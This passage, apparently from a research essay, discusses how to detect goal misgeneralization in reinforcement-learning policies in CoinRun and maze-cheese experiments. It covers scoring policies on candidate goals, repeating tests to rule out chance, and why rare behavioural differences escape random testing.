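A policy may act differently in a new situation only because it never learned what to do there. In the five-square CoinRun, half of the policies that fetch the coin in training move back and forth when the coin is at the left end. A search that rewards any disagreement with the coin-seeking policy accepts these policies just as it accepts those that run to the right end.

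Scoring the policies on candidate goals separates these groups, because the ones that move back and forth reach neither end. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used the same kind of check. Their policies that missed the cheese still reached the corner or the dish and did well on ordinary levels, so they had kept their skills and applied them to the wrong goal. But the check requires guessing the wrong goal, because a policy that pursues a goal nobody has listed looks incompetent.

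Repeating the test makes it easier to rule out differences due to chance. If one policy takes the coin in 11 of 20 episodes and another takes it in 9, chance could easily explain the difference. Chance is an unlikely explanation if one policy takes the coin in all 20 episodes and the other never does.

Policies can also differ only in situations nobody has tried. Suppose two policies act alike in all but one situation in 10,000. A thousand randomly chosen tests would miss the difference about 90 percent of the time. A directed search can do much better if nearby situations already reveal part of the problem. For instance, a mouse that heads for the corner fails when the cheese is almost anywhere else, so finding one such level helps the search find many more. If the difference appears only when several unusual conditions coincide, the policies still act alike in situations that meet only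 some of them, so those situations don't help guide the search.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept the maze walls fixed and tried the cheese in 122 positions, even some regret-trained policies failed to find it in a few of them. The researchers could check every position because the maze was small and they already knew to move the cheese.
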